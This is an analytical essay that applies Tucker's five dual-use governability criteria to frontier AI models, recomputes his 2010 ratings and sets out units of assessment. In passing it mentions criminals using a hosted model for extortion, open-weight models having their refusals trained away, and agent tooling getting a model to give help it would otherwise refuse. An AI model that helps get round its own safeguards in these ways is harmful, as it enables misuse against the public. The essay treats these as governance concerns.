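# Applying dual-use governability criteria to frontier AI models

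## Dual-use technology, frontier AI models and the origin of the criteria

A dual-use technology serves peaceful or beneficial purposes but can also serve military or harmful ones. Uranium enrichment produces fuel for power stations and material for bombs, and a fermenter that makes a commercial product can also grow a biological weapon. Governments want to prevent the harmful uses without losing the beneficial ones, which is much easier for some technologies than for others. Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in biological and chemical weapons, developed a procedure for judging how easy it is likely to be, which he published in 2010 and again in a 2012 book. The procedure rates a technology's governability, or how susceptible it is to governance, on five criteria: whether it takes the form of hardware or information (embodiment), how close it is to widespread commercial use (maturity),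 how many disciplines came together to create it (convergence), how fast it is improving (rate of advance) and how many countries have it (international diffusion).

Tucker had biology and chemistry in mind. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, now raise some of the same worries.

### Two meanings of "dual use"

The older meaning of "dual-use" distinguishes civilian from military uses. European Union law covers items "which can be used for both civil and military purposes" (quoted in Harris, 2016, *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*), and US export rules are worded similarly. The newer meaning distinguishes beneficial from harmful uses, whoever the user is. It took hold in the life sciences, and one contributor to *Limits of Dual Use*, a 2018 exchange of letters in Issues in Science and Technology, dates it to a single experiment in 2001. Australian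 researchers working on a contraceptive vaccine to control mice inserted a gene for an immune protein into the mousepox virus, and the normally mild virus became highly lethal, even to vaccinated mice.

The two meanings overlap only partly. A human virus altered in the same way would make a poor military weapon because nobody could control it after release, but an apocalyptic cult might still want to use it. Conversely, a drug that treats traumatised soldiers has a military use and is plainly beneficial.

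For AI, the chosen meaning of "dual-use" changes what counts as the problem. On the civil–military reading, the aim is to keep a rival army from obtaining a model or the chips to build one, and export controls are the obvious tool. On the beneficial–harmful reading, the person misusing a model may be a customer with no link to any state, whom export licences are poorly suited to stop. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, describe criminals who used Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, to choose which data to steal, set the ransom and write the threatening notes.

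Official texts differ in their terminology. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked in January 2025, defined "dual-use foundation models" as large models, trained on broad data, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition included models whose developers had added safeguards. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that the EU's AI Act covers some of the same risks without using the term.

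Both meanings of "dual-use", civil–military and beneficial–harmful, could cover almost any technology. Tucker (2010) concedes in *Double-Edged Innovations* that a hammer can be a murder weapon, and Toyota's pick-up trucks became a favourite vehicle of ISIS. Tucker therefore treats an innovation as a concern only if it adds to the destructive potential already available, in kind or in quantity. Boulanin and colleagues give three grounds for thinking that AI passes a test of this sort. It lets less skilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, it lets them work at a larger scale, and it may open new routes to harm, as when researchers showed that a generative model could design new toxic molecules. An assessment of frontier models needs the beneficial–harmful meaning and a similar threshold, since the civil–military meaning would miss most private misuse.

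### What a frontier model is

A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Frontier models are the most advanced foundation models. Most of the best-known ones are large language models, which take in text, and often images, and produce text or computer code.

A frontier AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, a computer feeds the model a passage of text, has it predict the next fragment of a word, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. The developer then trains the model further, on example answers and on scored attempts at tasks, so that it follows instructions, solves problems and refuses certain requests. Developers don't program the model's abilities by hand, so they have to test the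 finished model to find out what it can do.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is six operations per weight per fragment of text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training on that scale requires thousands of specialised chips, connected in a data centre that uses a lot of power. For comparison, the Centre for Future Generations noted in 2024 that several American universities held between 100 and 300 of the chips then most in demand.

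Copying a trained model is much easier than training one. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Running the model also takes far less computing power than training it, though a large model still needs powerful hardware.

How outsiders can use a model depends on who has its weights. A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's computers and users access the model over the internet, so the provider can filter requests, keep records, close accounts or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it, including by training away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can do the same. There are still good reasons to release weights. A 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, found that open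 weights reduce a few large developers' control of the market and let people use a model without handing over their data, but it also warned of risks to national security and safety.

Export control and nonproliferation policies already deal with dangerous technology that crosses borders. Export control requires sellers to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad. 42 countries coordinate their lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not legally binding. Nonproliferation is the wider effort to stop the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through treaties and, for some of these weapons, international inspectors. Both developed around physical things. The Wassenaar lists include some software, but they exclude software that is "generally available to the public", which fairly describes an open-weight model.

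### Tucker's problem

Tucker (1954–2011) had a biology degree from Yale and a doctorate in political science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He held several posts in the US government and went to Iraq in 1995 as a biological weapons inspector for the United Nations, as Kimball and Collina recount in their obituary, *In Memoriam*. By the time he edited *Double-Edged Innovations*, laboratories had built the viruses of polio, SARS and the 1918 influenza from scratch. He thought outright bans on such technologies unrealistic because they would sacrifice too much in medicine, agriculture and economic development. He saw no widely adopted method for judging how risky each new technology was and which controls would suit it. He and his co-authors used a common template to examine fourteen technologies, from the synthesis of viral genomes to magnetic stimulation of the brain. They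 rated each for its risk of misuse and its governability, and Tucker used the comparison to develop a decision procedure.

The traditional way to assess a weapons risk is to list the materials and machines needed to make the weapon and watch who acquires them. Several of Tucker's arguments imply that this is not enough. He judged that standard dual-use equipment was already regulated as far as it could be, so the neglected risk lay with newer technologies. Some of these technologies also let people bypass controls on materials. For example, someone who can assemble a virus from synthetic DNA does not need to steal it from a guarded collection. Tucker also counted people, processes and intangible information as parts of a technology, alongside equipment. He gave much attention to tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and that written instructions do not convey.

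The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how badly an equipment list can misrepresent a group's ability to make weapons. In the early 1990s it had money, trained scientists and costly production equipment, but its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain and it failed to cultivate botulinum toxin. Its biological attacks injured nobody, although its nerve gas, made in limited amounts, did kill. The cult also owned a machine for copying DNA, a standard laboratory device that would look alarming on an inventory. According to one account that Tucker cites, the cult used it only in an initiation rite built around the leader's DNA.

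Tucker reports a dispute over how long a lack of skill will continue to stop such groups. Kathleen Vogel studied the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus and found that the researchers relied heavily on unwritten know-how, particularly when preparing the cell extracts that turn a synthetic genome into infectious virus. She doubts that terrorists could easily repeat the work. Christopher Chyba and Gerald Epstein reply that automation, kits and commercial services keep making specialist techniques more accessible to people with modest training. Tucker himself cautions that this "de-skilling" usually affects one or two steps in a long process, and that growing, processing and delivering an agent are harder than obtaining it. Much the same dispute applies to AI, since a model that can coach a novice through a procedure might supply some of the know-how that the written protocol leaves out.

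Tucker's comparison of nuclear and biological technology explains why he wanted criteria that look at the character of a technology:

| | Weapon-grade uranium and plutonium | Pathogenic bacteria and viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Man-made, absent from nature | Available from natural sources |
| Production | Difficult and costly | Self-replicating |
| Accounting | Possible by quantity | Impossible by quantity |
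| Civilian uses | Few | Many, in science and medicine |
| Detection at a distance | Possible, through radiation | Impossible |
| Pace of the technology | Slow; basic methods stable for decades | Exponential in many areas |

Fences and inventories work for fissile material because each kilogram is expensive to make and its loss shows up in the inventory. They work much less well for a biological culture that anyone can regrow from a few cells.

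Making a frontier model is a large industrial undertaking, closer to producing plutonium than to growing bacteria. Copying one is more like growing bacteria, because once the weights are public, another copy costs almost nothing and no inventory can keep track. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) identifies speed of diffusion as the key difference between AI and nuclear technology, since models spread cheaply after release while fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure. This is right about open-weight models, but much less clearly so about a hosted model whose weights never leave a guarded data centre.

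### Earlier attempts to carry the approach over

People who compare dual-use technologies tend to regard information technology as hard to govern. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Concluding Observations*, the last chapter of the volume that Harris introduces, ranks nuclear technology as the most governable of three technologies, biological technology somewhere in the middle and information technology as the least governable.

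Herbert Lin, who wrote that volume's chapter on information technology, doubts that the field as a whole belongs on such a list. In *Creative Uses of IT*, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter report him as arguing that information technology is not dual-use in the way that physics, biology and chemistry are, because it is general-purpose and does no direct harm in itself. But Lin's own text, *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, groups information technology with physics and biology as broad fields with countless applications, only some of which raise dual-use concerns. He remarks that pencils are information technology too, and that criminals use them, yet the public hardly worries about their misuse. He does call cyber weapons dual-use, meaning programs designed to damage, block or spy on someone's computer system. If information technology in general really is a medium for expressing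 thought, he finds meaningful governance of it "hard to imagine".

On either reading, the objection is serious for anyone who proposes to score "AI" as a whole. It has less force against scoring a particular model, which is a definite product with a definite owner. But a frontier model is far less specific than a cyber weapon, because its makers do not design it for attack, and Lin's distinction does not settle how to treat something in between.

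Riebe and colleagues work at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where Tucker taught for a semester in 2010, according to the biographical entry *Jonathan B. Tucker*. They borrow his range of governance measures, which runs from binding law through self-regulation to codes of conduct. They match these measures to the stages of research and development, with lighter measures such as risk education while research is under way and export controls once there is a product to trade. They then examine encryption, software for breaking into computers, and AI, but do not rate any of the three on Tucker's five criteria.

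Riebe's dissertation, *Technology Assessment of Dual-Use ICTs* (2023), goes further into assessment. It brings together eight studies on how to monitor, govern and design dual-use information technology, and cites Tucker for the principle that an assessor must look at a technology's characteristics. Her governance cases, autonomous weapons and US encryption rules since 1990, both point to the central role of private companies. For monitoring, she and her colleagues used LinkedIn career histories and a network of 804 patents related to AI and arms production to measure diffusion, meaning the movement of innovations between civilian and military research. They found little of it. Tucker uses diffusion to mean the number of countries that have the technology, so this finding does not imply a low score on Tucker's scale, since a technology could reach fifty countries while hardly passing between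 civilian and defence laboratories in any of them.

Another line of work starts from the rules for "dual-use research of concern" in the life sciences. In 2007 a US advisory board listed seven kinds of result that should prompt closer review of an experiment, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or a vaccine less effective. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, rewrite all seven for language models. For example, they adapt the criterion on defeating an immunisation to cover outrunning countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking, and the one on widening a pathogen's host range to cover cutting costs so that a wider range of people can mount an attack. They conclude that research on generative AI qualifies as research of concern, but stress that this does not imply a ban.

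The translation is loose in places, and almost any capable language model would meet the rewritten categories, so they do little to distinguish models that need strict control from those that do not. Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite Alpaca, a cheap model from Stanford, to show that individuals can replicate a foundation model, but Alpaca was adapted from weights that Meta had already trained, and Meta had borne the main cost. Grinbaum and Adomaitis openly acknowledge other limits. The life-science rules take effect mainly through government funding, whereas private money pays for most large language models. The US guidelines also asked biologists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", an instruction that proved very hard to follow in the laboratory. Even a better translation would answer only half of Tucker's question,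 because a list of worrying results can show that there is reason to worry but not whether anyone can control the technology.

Other studies of AI also take different approaches. RAND, an American research institute, compared AI with four historical examples of technology governance. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) judges foundation models by how easily an observer can tell civilian from military use. It argues that this gets harder as models become more general and more knowledgeable, and easier where converting a civilian model to military work is expensive. No published study appears to have rated a foundation model on all five of Tucker's criteria.

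## How the assessment works, and how reliable its scores are

Tucker ends the 2010 report with a "decision algorithm" of eight steps that officials can apply to any emerging technology.

### The eight steps

1. Monitor research in universities, government and industry for technologies that someone could misuse.
2. Rate the risk of misuse as low, medium or high, using four factors: ease of misuse, accessibility, magnitude of potential harm and imminence.
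3. If the risk is low, stop, but keep the technology on a watch list.
4. If the risk is medium or high, rate governability on the five criteria.
5. If governability is low, rely mainly on normative measures, such as codes of conduct, education and channels for whistleblowers.
6. If governability is medium, consider soft law too, meaning voluntary guidelines and self-regulation.
7. If governability is high, consider the full range, including hard law, meaning binding rules.
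8. Weigh the costs and benefits of the candidate measures, and put together a package that lowers the risk at a price the main interested parties will accept.

Steps 5, 6 and 7 are alternatives, so no technology goes through more than five steps. A technology with a low risk of misuse goes through only three.

Tucker found that hardly anyone monitored continuously. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, reviewed advances in science every five years. Tucker quotes Nicholas Sims, a specialist on the treaty, who thought this was far too slow for biology and wanted experts to review them every year.

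In step 2 the assessor rates each of the four factors low, medium or high and averages the ratings. To receive a medium or high rating, the technology must also pass Tucker's test of adding to the harm that existing technology allows. Transcranial magnetic stimulation, which acts on the brain through the skull with magnetic pulses, fails that test because it can hurt only one person at a time, however easy the machines are to buy. The assessor assumes that somebody wants to do harm and does not estimate how likely that is.

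In an earlier chapter Tucker words the matching of ratings to measures more strictly. There, a medium rating means that only soft-law and normative measures are feasible, and a low one that only normative measures are possible. In the final list he writes "focus primarily on" and "consider". The looser wording fits better with his own menu of measures, which he arranges by whom or what they act on. A selection from it:

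| Target | Hard law | Soft law | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Treaties, national export controls | Export-control groups such as the Australia Group | International norms |
| Institution | Registration, on-site inspection | Industry standards, biosafety committees | Outreach, pressure from customers |
| Individual | Security vetting | Voluntary guidelines | Codes of conduct, whistleblowing channels |
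| Product | Licensing | Technical standards, screening of orders | Training sales staff to know their customers |
| Knowledge | Classification, "deemed export" rules | Review before publication | Transparency |

Technologies that consist of knowledge usually score low, but the assessment still lists hard-law measures for knowledge. A government can classify research, or treat sharing controlled know-how with a foreign national as an export that needs a licence. So a low score can't literally mean that binding rules are impossible.

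The stage at which a measure intervenes matters, as well as its target. For synthetic DNA, Tucker describes registering the machines that make it (upstream), licensing the companies that sell it (midstream), and checking each order for dangerous sequences (downstream).

Step 8 can overturn the results of the earlier steps, since a high governability rating only makes binding rules an option. The assessor asks how much risk a measure would remove, how much of the technology's benefit it would sacrifice, and what compliance would cost, including business lost to foreign competitors. Tucker warns that in a fast-moving field such as synthetic genomics, the costs of formal regulation may exceed the risk of misuse, even where regulation could work. Treaties take years to negotiate and may then prove too rigid. He also expects the weighing to be biased, since developers exaggerate benefits and play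 down distant risks, while other people exaggerate unlikely catastrophes.

### The five scoring rules

All five scores measure governability, so a "high" score for international diffusion means that few countries have the technology, not that it is widespread.

| Criterion | High governability | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Hardware | Mixture of hardware and information | Intangible information |
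| Maturity | Advanced development to early sales | Widespread commercial use | Early research |
| Convergence | One discipline, or very few | Several | Many |
| Rate of advance | Slow, or levelled off | Steady | Rapid or exponential |
| International diffusion | A few countries | More, but still limited | Most countries with the relevant industry |

Tucker defines all three levels only for embodiment and maturity. For the other criteria he gives only the direction, and the middle column above is based on how he scored his cases.

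Hardware scores highest on embodiment because officials can register a machine or stop it at a border, whereas people can share information unnoticed. Tucker thinks formal regulation is especially difficult for largely intangible techniques that laboratories everywhere already use, such as the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method for copying DNA.

Maturity is the only criterion on which the middle of the range scores highest, because nobody can tell early in research how dangerous a technology will be, and it is usually too late to control once it has spread widely. Tucker puts the "sweet spot" between advanced development and the first sales, when there is a definite product to regulate but still very few makers and buyers. Widespread commercial use scores medium rather than low, presumably because a regulator can at least deal with identifiable sellers.

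Convergence makes governance harder because each discipline has its own practitioners, jargon and level of awareness of misuse, so a regulator has more communities to persuade. Tucker allows an exception where the whole technology depends on one element. Synthetic biology, for example, draws on several fields, but its practitioners all need machine-made DNA, which gives regulators a single place to intervene.

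An assessor judges the rate of advance by changes in a technology's speed, throughput, accuracy or cost. Rules are hard to keep up to date when a technology advances quickly. But Tucker notes that slow progress isn't always reassuring, because some technologies improve gradually and become useful for harm only after they cross a threshold.

International diffusion matters because governments have to coordinate their rules, which is harder when fifty countries have the technology than when two or three do.

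### A worked case: chemical micro process devices

Amy Smithson of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies wrote the 2010 report's chapter on miniature chemical equipment. The devices are reactors, mixers and heat exchangers, some no bigger than a credit card, with channels less than a millimetre wide. The channels have a large wall area for the small amount of chemical they hold, so heat escapes quickly, and sensors can keep the reaction steady. This makes reactions that might explode in an ordinary vessel manageable. Operators increase output by adding identical channels in parallel instead of moving to a bigger vessel, where the chemistry may behave differently. One device with 4,000 channels could process seven tons of chemicals an hour.

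Smithson was worried about nerve gas. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, could make small amounts of sarin and built a $10 million plant to produce 70 tons of it, but never mastered production at the larger scale. Neighbours complained of fumes, technicians fell ill, and an accident in November 1994 stopped production. Libya's technicians also failed to scale up a key step in making nerve agent, so when the country opened its sites to inspectors in 2004, it had about 23 metric tons of mustard agent but no nerve agent. Smithson argues that micro devices might have solved the scale-up problem for both programmes. They would also have removed the need for the exhaust stacks and large cooling equipment that intelligence agencies use to recognise a weapons plant.

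The risk rating follows from this. Ease of misuse is medium, because adapting a nerve-agent recipe to the devices takes advanced training and hands-on practice. Accessibility is high, since about 20 companies sold the devices in 2009, mostly over the web and without restrictions. Magnitude of harm and imminence are both high. Counting low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2.75, and the overall rating is high. The assessment goes on to governability:

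| Criterion | Score | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | High | Primarily hardware |
| Maturity | High | On sale, but from a limited number of manufacturers |
| Convergence | Medium | Combines advanced machining, specialised materials and the theory of very small-scale reactions |
| Rate of advance | High | Growing number of applications and types of device |
| International diffusion | Medium | About 20 vendors in Europe, the United States, Japan and China |

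These scores average 2.6, the best result of any technology in the study, and Tucker labels governability high. The high score for rate of advance looks wrong, because it should mean slow progress, yet the stated reason is growth. Smithson describes a field that had moved from laboratory tool to industrial production and already accounted for roughly a third of manufacturing in pharmaceuticals and fine chemicals. Changing that score to medium would lower the average to 2.4.

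A high rating means that every kind of measure can be considered, and Smithson reviews the options. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention track chemicals, not equipment, and changing that would take a major political effort. The Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, listed reactors of more than 100 litres, far larger than any micro device. Adding micro devices to the list would help, but she thinks exporters would need licences only for sales to suspect buyers, not for sales to domestic customers or friendly countries. National rules could require companies to screen customers and report sales. She judges that the quickest and most comprehensive option would be for the manufacturers to regulate themselves, as gene-synthesis companies had begun to do, but the device manufacturers had no worldwide trade association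 to organise this.

Smithson leaned towards soft law for this technology, even though it was the most governable in the study and the one for which hard law looked most promising. The two findings are compatible because the high rating depends on a small number of companies selling a physical product, which also makes self-regulation easier. The rating covers little of the technology, however. Smithson saw no point in controlling the know-how, which had been public for over a decade, or the manufacturing methods, which any country that makes computer chips already has. Only the sale of finished devices offered a good point of control, and that would not last if the number of manufacturers grew to about 100 within ten years, as industry insiders expected.

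### Recomputing the averages

Tucker says he averaged the five scores to reach each overall rating, but he does not print the averages. The table below gives them, again with low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3. It has fifteen rows for fourteen case studies because he scored bioregulators (chemicals that regulate the body's own processes) separately from peptide synthesis, a way of making many of them.

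| Technology | Embodiment | Maturity | Convergence | Rate | Diffusion | Average | Tucker's governability label | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical micro process devices | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | High | High |
| Transcranial magnetic stimulation | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | High | Low |
| Aerosol vaccines | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | Medium | Low |
| Gene therapy | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 | High | Low |
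| Viral genome synthesis | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | High | High |
| Combinatorial chemistry (making and screening compounds in bulk) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | Medium | High |
| Peptide synthesis | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | Medium | Medium |
| Protein engineering | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | Medium | Medium |
| Personal genomics | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | Medium | Low |
| Bioregulators | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | Medium | Medium |
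| DNA shuffling (recombining genes and selecting the results) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | Low | High |
| Synthetic biology with standard parts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | Low | Low |
| RNA interference (switching genes off) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | Low | Medium |
| Neuropsychopharmacology (drugs that act on the mind) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | Low | High |
| Rational vaccine design | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | Low | Medium |

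The labels broadly follow the averages, but three pairs of technologies have identical averages and different labels. Magnetic stimulation and aerosol vaccines both average 2.4, but Tucker labels one high and the other medium. He does the same with viral genome synthesis and combinatorial chemistry, which both average 2.0. Bioregulators and DNA shuffling both average 1.6, but he labels them medium and low. Any choice of cut-offs would therefore contradict at least three of his fifteen labels.

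Tucker's risk labels match his averages more closely than his governability labels do. Rounding each risk average to the nearest whole number, with halves going up, reproduces fourteen of the fifteen labels. The exception is magnetic stimulation, which averages 1.75 and is rated low, while three other technologies with the same average are rated medium. Tucker's rule about harm beyond existing technology explains the lower rating. The same rounding reproduces only eleven of the fifteen governability labels. Viral genome synthesis, gene therapy and magnetic stimulation are rated one grade higher than their rounded averages, and DNA shuffling is rated one grade lower.

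All three technologies with inflated labels were already under some form of control. Tucker says that gene therapy and magnetic stimulation rate high because regulators already control their clinical use, and gene-synthesis companies had begun to screen their orders. The raters seem to have considered existing controls in addition to the five criteria. This is sensible, since a technology with a working regulator is easier to govern, but it amounts to an unstated sixth criterion. The raters also applied it unevenly, because aerosol vaccines need medical approval too but stayed at medium.

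Some of these discrepancies have no practical effect. Magnetic stimulation, aerosol vaccines and gene therapy all have a low risk of misuse, so the procedure stops before using their governability ratings. In the other two pairs, the discrepancy affects which measures a technology qualifies for. Viral genome synthesis qualifies for binding rules, while combinatorial chemistry, with the same risk rating and the same average, qualifies only for soft law. DNA shuffling has a higher risk of misuse than bioregulators but gets only normative measures, while bioregulators get soft law.

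Tucker rates magnetic stimulation as highly governable, but Jonathan Moreno, who wrote the report's chapter on it, calls its susceptibility to governance "fairly low, particularly in the long-term". Moreno points out that governing it could mean regulating experiments and treatments or regulating sales of the machines. Medical regulators can oversee domestic experiments and treatments, but for machines sold abroad, it would be hard to verify whether the buyer was treating depression or testing ways to interrogate prisoners. An assessor who has not decided which activity to govern can defend either rating, because Tucker's fits treatment and Moreno's fits exports.

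Further problems appear in the individual scores, where similar facts earn different grades:

- Tucker describes progress in gene therapy as incremental and scores it high on rate of advance. He describes peptide synthesis as incremental too and scores it medium. Combinatorial chemistry had levelled off, which by his rule should be high, and it gets a medium.
- He lists four contributing fields for RNA interference and four for viral genome synthesis, but scores convergence low for the first technology and medium for the second.
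- He defines diffusion by countries but often counts companies. Magnetic stimulation scores high with at least nine American and European suppliers, although Moreno names manufacturers in seven countries, China and Israel among them.
- He describes viral genome synthesis as a hybrid of machines and know-how, which should earn a medium on embodiment, and scores it high. Correcting this alone lowers its average from 2.0 to 1.8, level with peptide synthesis.

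Changing one criterion by one grade moves a technology's average by 0.2, which is enough to change the overall rating of several technologies. Even the micro process devices would round down to medium overall if their rate of advance were corrected to medium. Convergence barely distinguishes the technologies, since eleven of the fifteen score medium on it.

A more general objection is that averaging treats the step from low to medium as equal to the step from medium to high, when the ratings only give an order. Averaging also lets a good score on one criterion make up for a bad score on another. Gene therapy was rated high overall even though it is mainly a technique and has the lowest score for embodiment. By contrast, Tucker attributes the low rating of DNA shuffling to the intangible knowledge and widely available materials behind such technologies, as though these were enough to decide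 the rating regardless of the other scores.

Tucker knew that his governability rating was weaker than his risk rating. He calls the averages "rough" and acknowledges that the rankings' meaning is "less clear-cut" than for risk, because the criteria do not all rise and fall with governability. He also briefly mentions a different test, in which meeting most of the five criteria indicates high governability. If "meeting" means scoring high, only the micro process devices pass. Read this way, the test is stricter than the standard behind his labels and arguably better for deciding where to try binding rules.

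### The 2012 ratings and the reviewers

The 2012 book *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* rated the technologies again. Michael Moodie, a former assistant director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reported the new ratings in *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, his review of the book for the Arms Control Association. Only micro process devices now ranked high for both risk and governability. Viral genome synthesis, which had ranked high on both in 2010, dropped to a combination of high and medium. Drugs that act on the mind were now in that group too, so their governability must have risen from low to at least medium.

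Tucker responds to changes like these by saying that the case studies are snapshots, which someone should revisit as the technologies develop. That is plausible for viral genome synthesis. In May 2010, two months before the report came out, the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a synthetic bacterial genome of more than a million DNA letters, so the field was clearly moving fast. (Moodie does not say whether risk or governability fell.) The explanation is less plausible for the drugs. A technology can become easier to govern if its progress slows, but in 2010 Tucker had scored these drugs low on three of the five criteria. One was diffusion, because the technology had spread to every country with a pharmaceutical industry, and countries seldom lose a technology they have. The raters more likely changed their minds. Changes over time also cannot explain the three pairs of identical averages,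 which come from one table on one date.

Moodie thought the ratings had to be subjective because so many complicated factors went into them. He didn't hold this against the authors, and he trusted the results more because a team had discussed them. But he asked whether another group of equal expertise would have reached the same conclusions in every case. This mattered because Tucker and his co-author Kirk Bansak wanted a new office, perhaps within the Executive Office of the President, to apply the framework and set priorities. A different panel's ratings might have sent money and regulation elsewhere. Moodie seems to have been right to ask, since the technologies rated in the top group changed between 2010 and 2012 under the same editor.

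The best defence of the ratings is that Tucker gives a short reason for nearly every score, so a reader can find a score that looks wrong, change it and see whether the result changes, as with the micro process devices above. A panel that gave only a rating of "high" would be just as subjective and much harder to correct. The scores can also be used more modestly, to compare technologies with one another. A committee of the US National Academies drew on Tucker's framework, among others, when it designed its own for synthetic biology, and the National Academies' *Selected Prior Analyses Used to Inform the Framework* describes Tucker's as a tool mainly for assessing relative risk. The 2010 results hold up fairly well as a rough ordering. The micro process devices come first on any reading, and rational vaccine design comes last. The labels are unreliable in the middle range, between about 1.6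 and 2.4, which includes ten of the fifteen technologies.

Moodie's other main complaint is about the step after scoring, where the book keeps recommending "tailored" packages of measures but offers almost no guidance on which measures to include or how to fit them together. He quotes the advice that formal regulation is more likely to be cost-effective where governability is high, and remarks that this won't take a policymaker very far. In the 2010 report, at least, Tucker does supply the menu of measures, the points of intervention and the questions for weighing costs. These narrow the choice without settling it. In the worked case, the choice between an export list and self-regulation depended far more on Smithson's knowledge of the industry than on the scores.

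Moodie also argues that risk assessment and governance could have the most effect in the early stages of a technology, when uncertainty is greatest, because people can still steer its development. Tucker gives that stage the lowest score for maturity. Both can be right if they have different measures in mind. A regulator can't sensibly license a product that does not exist, but a funder can attach conditions to research, and scientists can agree on norms. A low score for an immature technology is then a reason to choose light measures early rather than wait. Moodie expects people with bad intentions to work in countries that have no governance strategy. Tucker's diffusion score counts how many countries have a technology but not how well each controls it, so the score would not show that one supplier country out of three had weak controls.

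In *Innovation, Dual use, and Security* (2013), his review of the same book for the journal BioScience, Robert Hunt Sprinkle writes that he has seen none better on the subject. His doubts are about embodiment, which he finds hard to define. He suspects that it is a metaphor from computing, based on software and hardware, that some of the contributors had to strain to apply. He reports that one of them, Alexander Kelle, who wrote on synthetic biology with standard parts, objected that DNA encodes information but is also tangible.

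The 2010 scheme has a middle category for hybrids. This works for combinatorial chemistry, where the robot and the software that runs it are separate things. It works less well for DNA, because the molecule and the information are the same object. A biologist can read a strand into a computer file, email the file, and have a company turn it back into a strand. Tucker's scores for two technologies that depend on the same synthetic DNA show the difficulty. He calls standard-parts synthetic biology "materials-based", with a vital element of information technology, but scores its embodiment low, as if it were pure information. Viral genome synthesis, which he calls a hybrid, gets a high score, as if it were pure hardware.

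The criterion is still useful despite Kelle's objection, but an assessor should ask where genetic information has to become matter before it can do harm, because whether DNA is "really" matter or information has no useful answer. In 2010, the answer was a fairly small number of companies with the equipment and skill to make long stretches of DNA. Those companies could check an order before filling it, even though nobody could have stopped the customer from emailing the sequence.

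## Choosing what to score and judging the risk of misuse

Tucker and his co-authors scored fairly specific things, such as a type of machine or a laboratory technique, but "frontier AI" can mean a data centre, an online service, a file or a body of published research. A government's chances of controlling each are very different, so an assessor has to separate them before scoring anything.

### Four units of assessment

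| Unit | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | The chips, electricity, data and staff that go into training one very large model | What people do with the finished model; models that need less computing power |
| Hosted model | Weights on the provider's computers, with the provider's filters, records and user accounts | Stolen copies; rival models elsewhere |
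| Released weights | The downloadable file and every copy or altered version of it | The hardware that users need to run it |
| Methods for building models | Research papers, computer code and engineers' know-how | The chips and money that it takes to apply them |

The choice of what to score can settle the governability rating before anyone applies the criteria. Suppose a government asks two committees how governable frontier AI is. One scores the training run and rates governability high, because a run is hard to hide or move. The other scores the methods and rates it low, because companies and universities have published many of them. Neither committee is mistaken, since they scored different things. Tucker and Moreno disagreed about magnetic stimulation for much the same reason.

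The safest course is to score all four units and label each score. An assessor who has time for only one should choose the unit that a rule would have to act on to address the harm of concern. That unit is the hosted model if the concern is customers using a chatbot for extortion, or the released weights if it is a group running an altered model in private. A reassuring score for the training run is very little evidence about either risk.

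One unit can also become another. A company that hosts a model may later release the weights or have them stolen, and a rating for the hosted model holds only until then. Published methods can weaken restrictions on the other units too, because withholding a tool achieves less if someone can have an AI agent rebuild it from public information (UK AI Security Institute, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026).

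Assessors also need to define what counts as part of the "model". Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, point out that software that lets a model plan, run other programs and act on the results can make it more capable, and can even get it to provide help that it would refuse to give on its own. A score for a hosted model should therefore cover the tools that the provider supplies with it, and a score for released weights should allow for tools that users might add. Specialised models that design proteins or genomes belong in a separate assessment. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of those that the surveyors examined closely and judged potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source.

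### What the misuse rating asks

In Tucker's misuse rating, ease of misuse is how little expertise a person needs to do harm with the technology, and accessibility is how easily that person can get hold of it. Magnitude of harm is how bad the result could be, and imminence is how soon it could happen. All four concern deliberate misuse, so the rating leaves out harm that a model causes without a malicious user.

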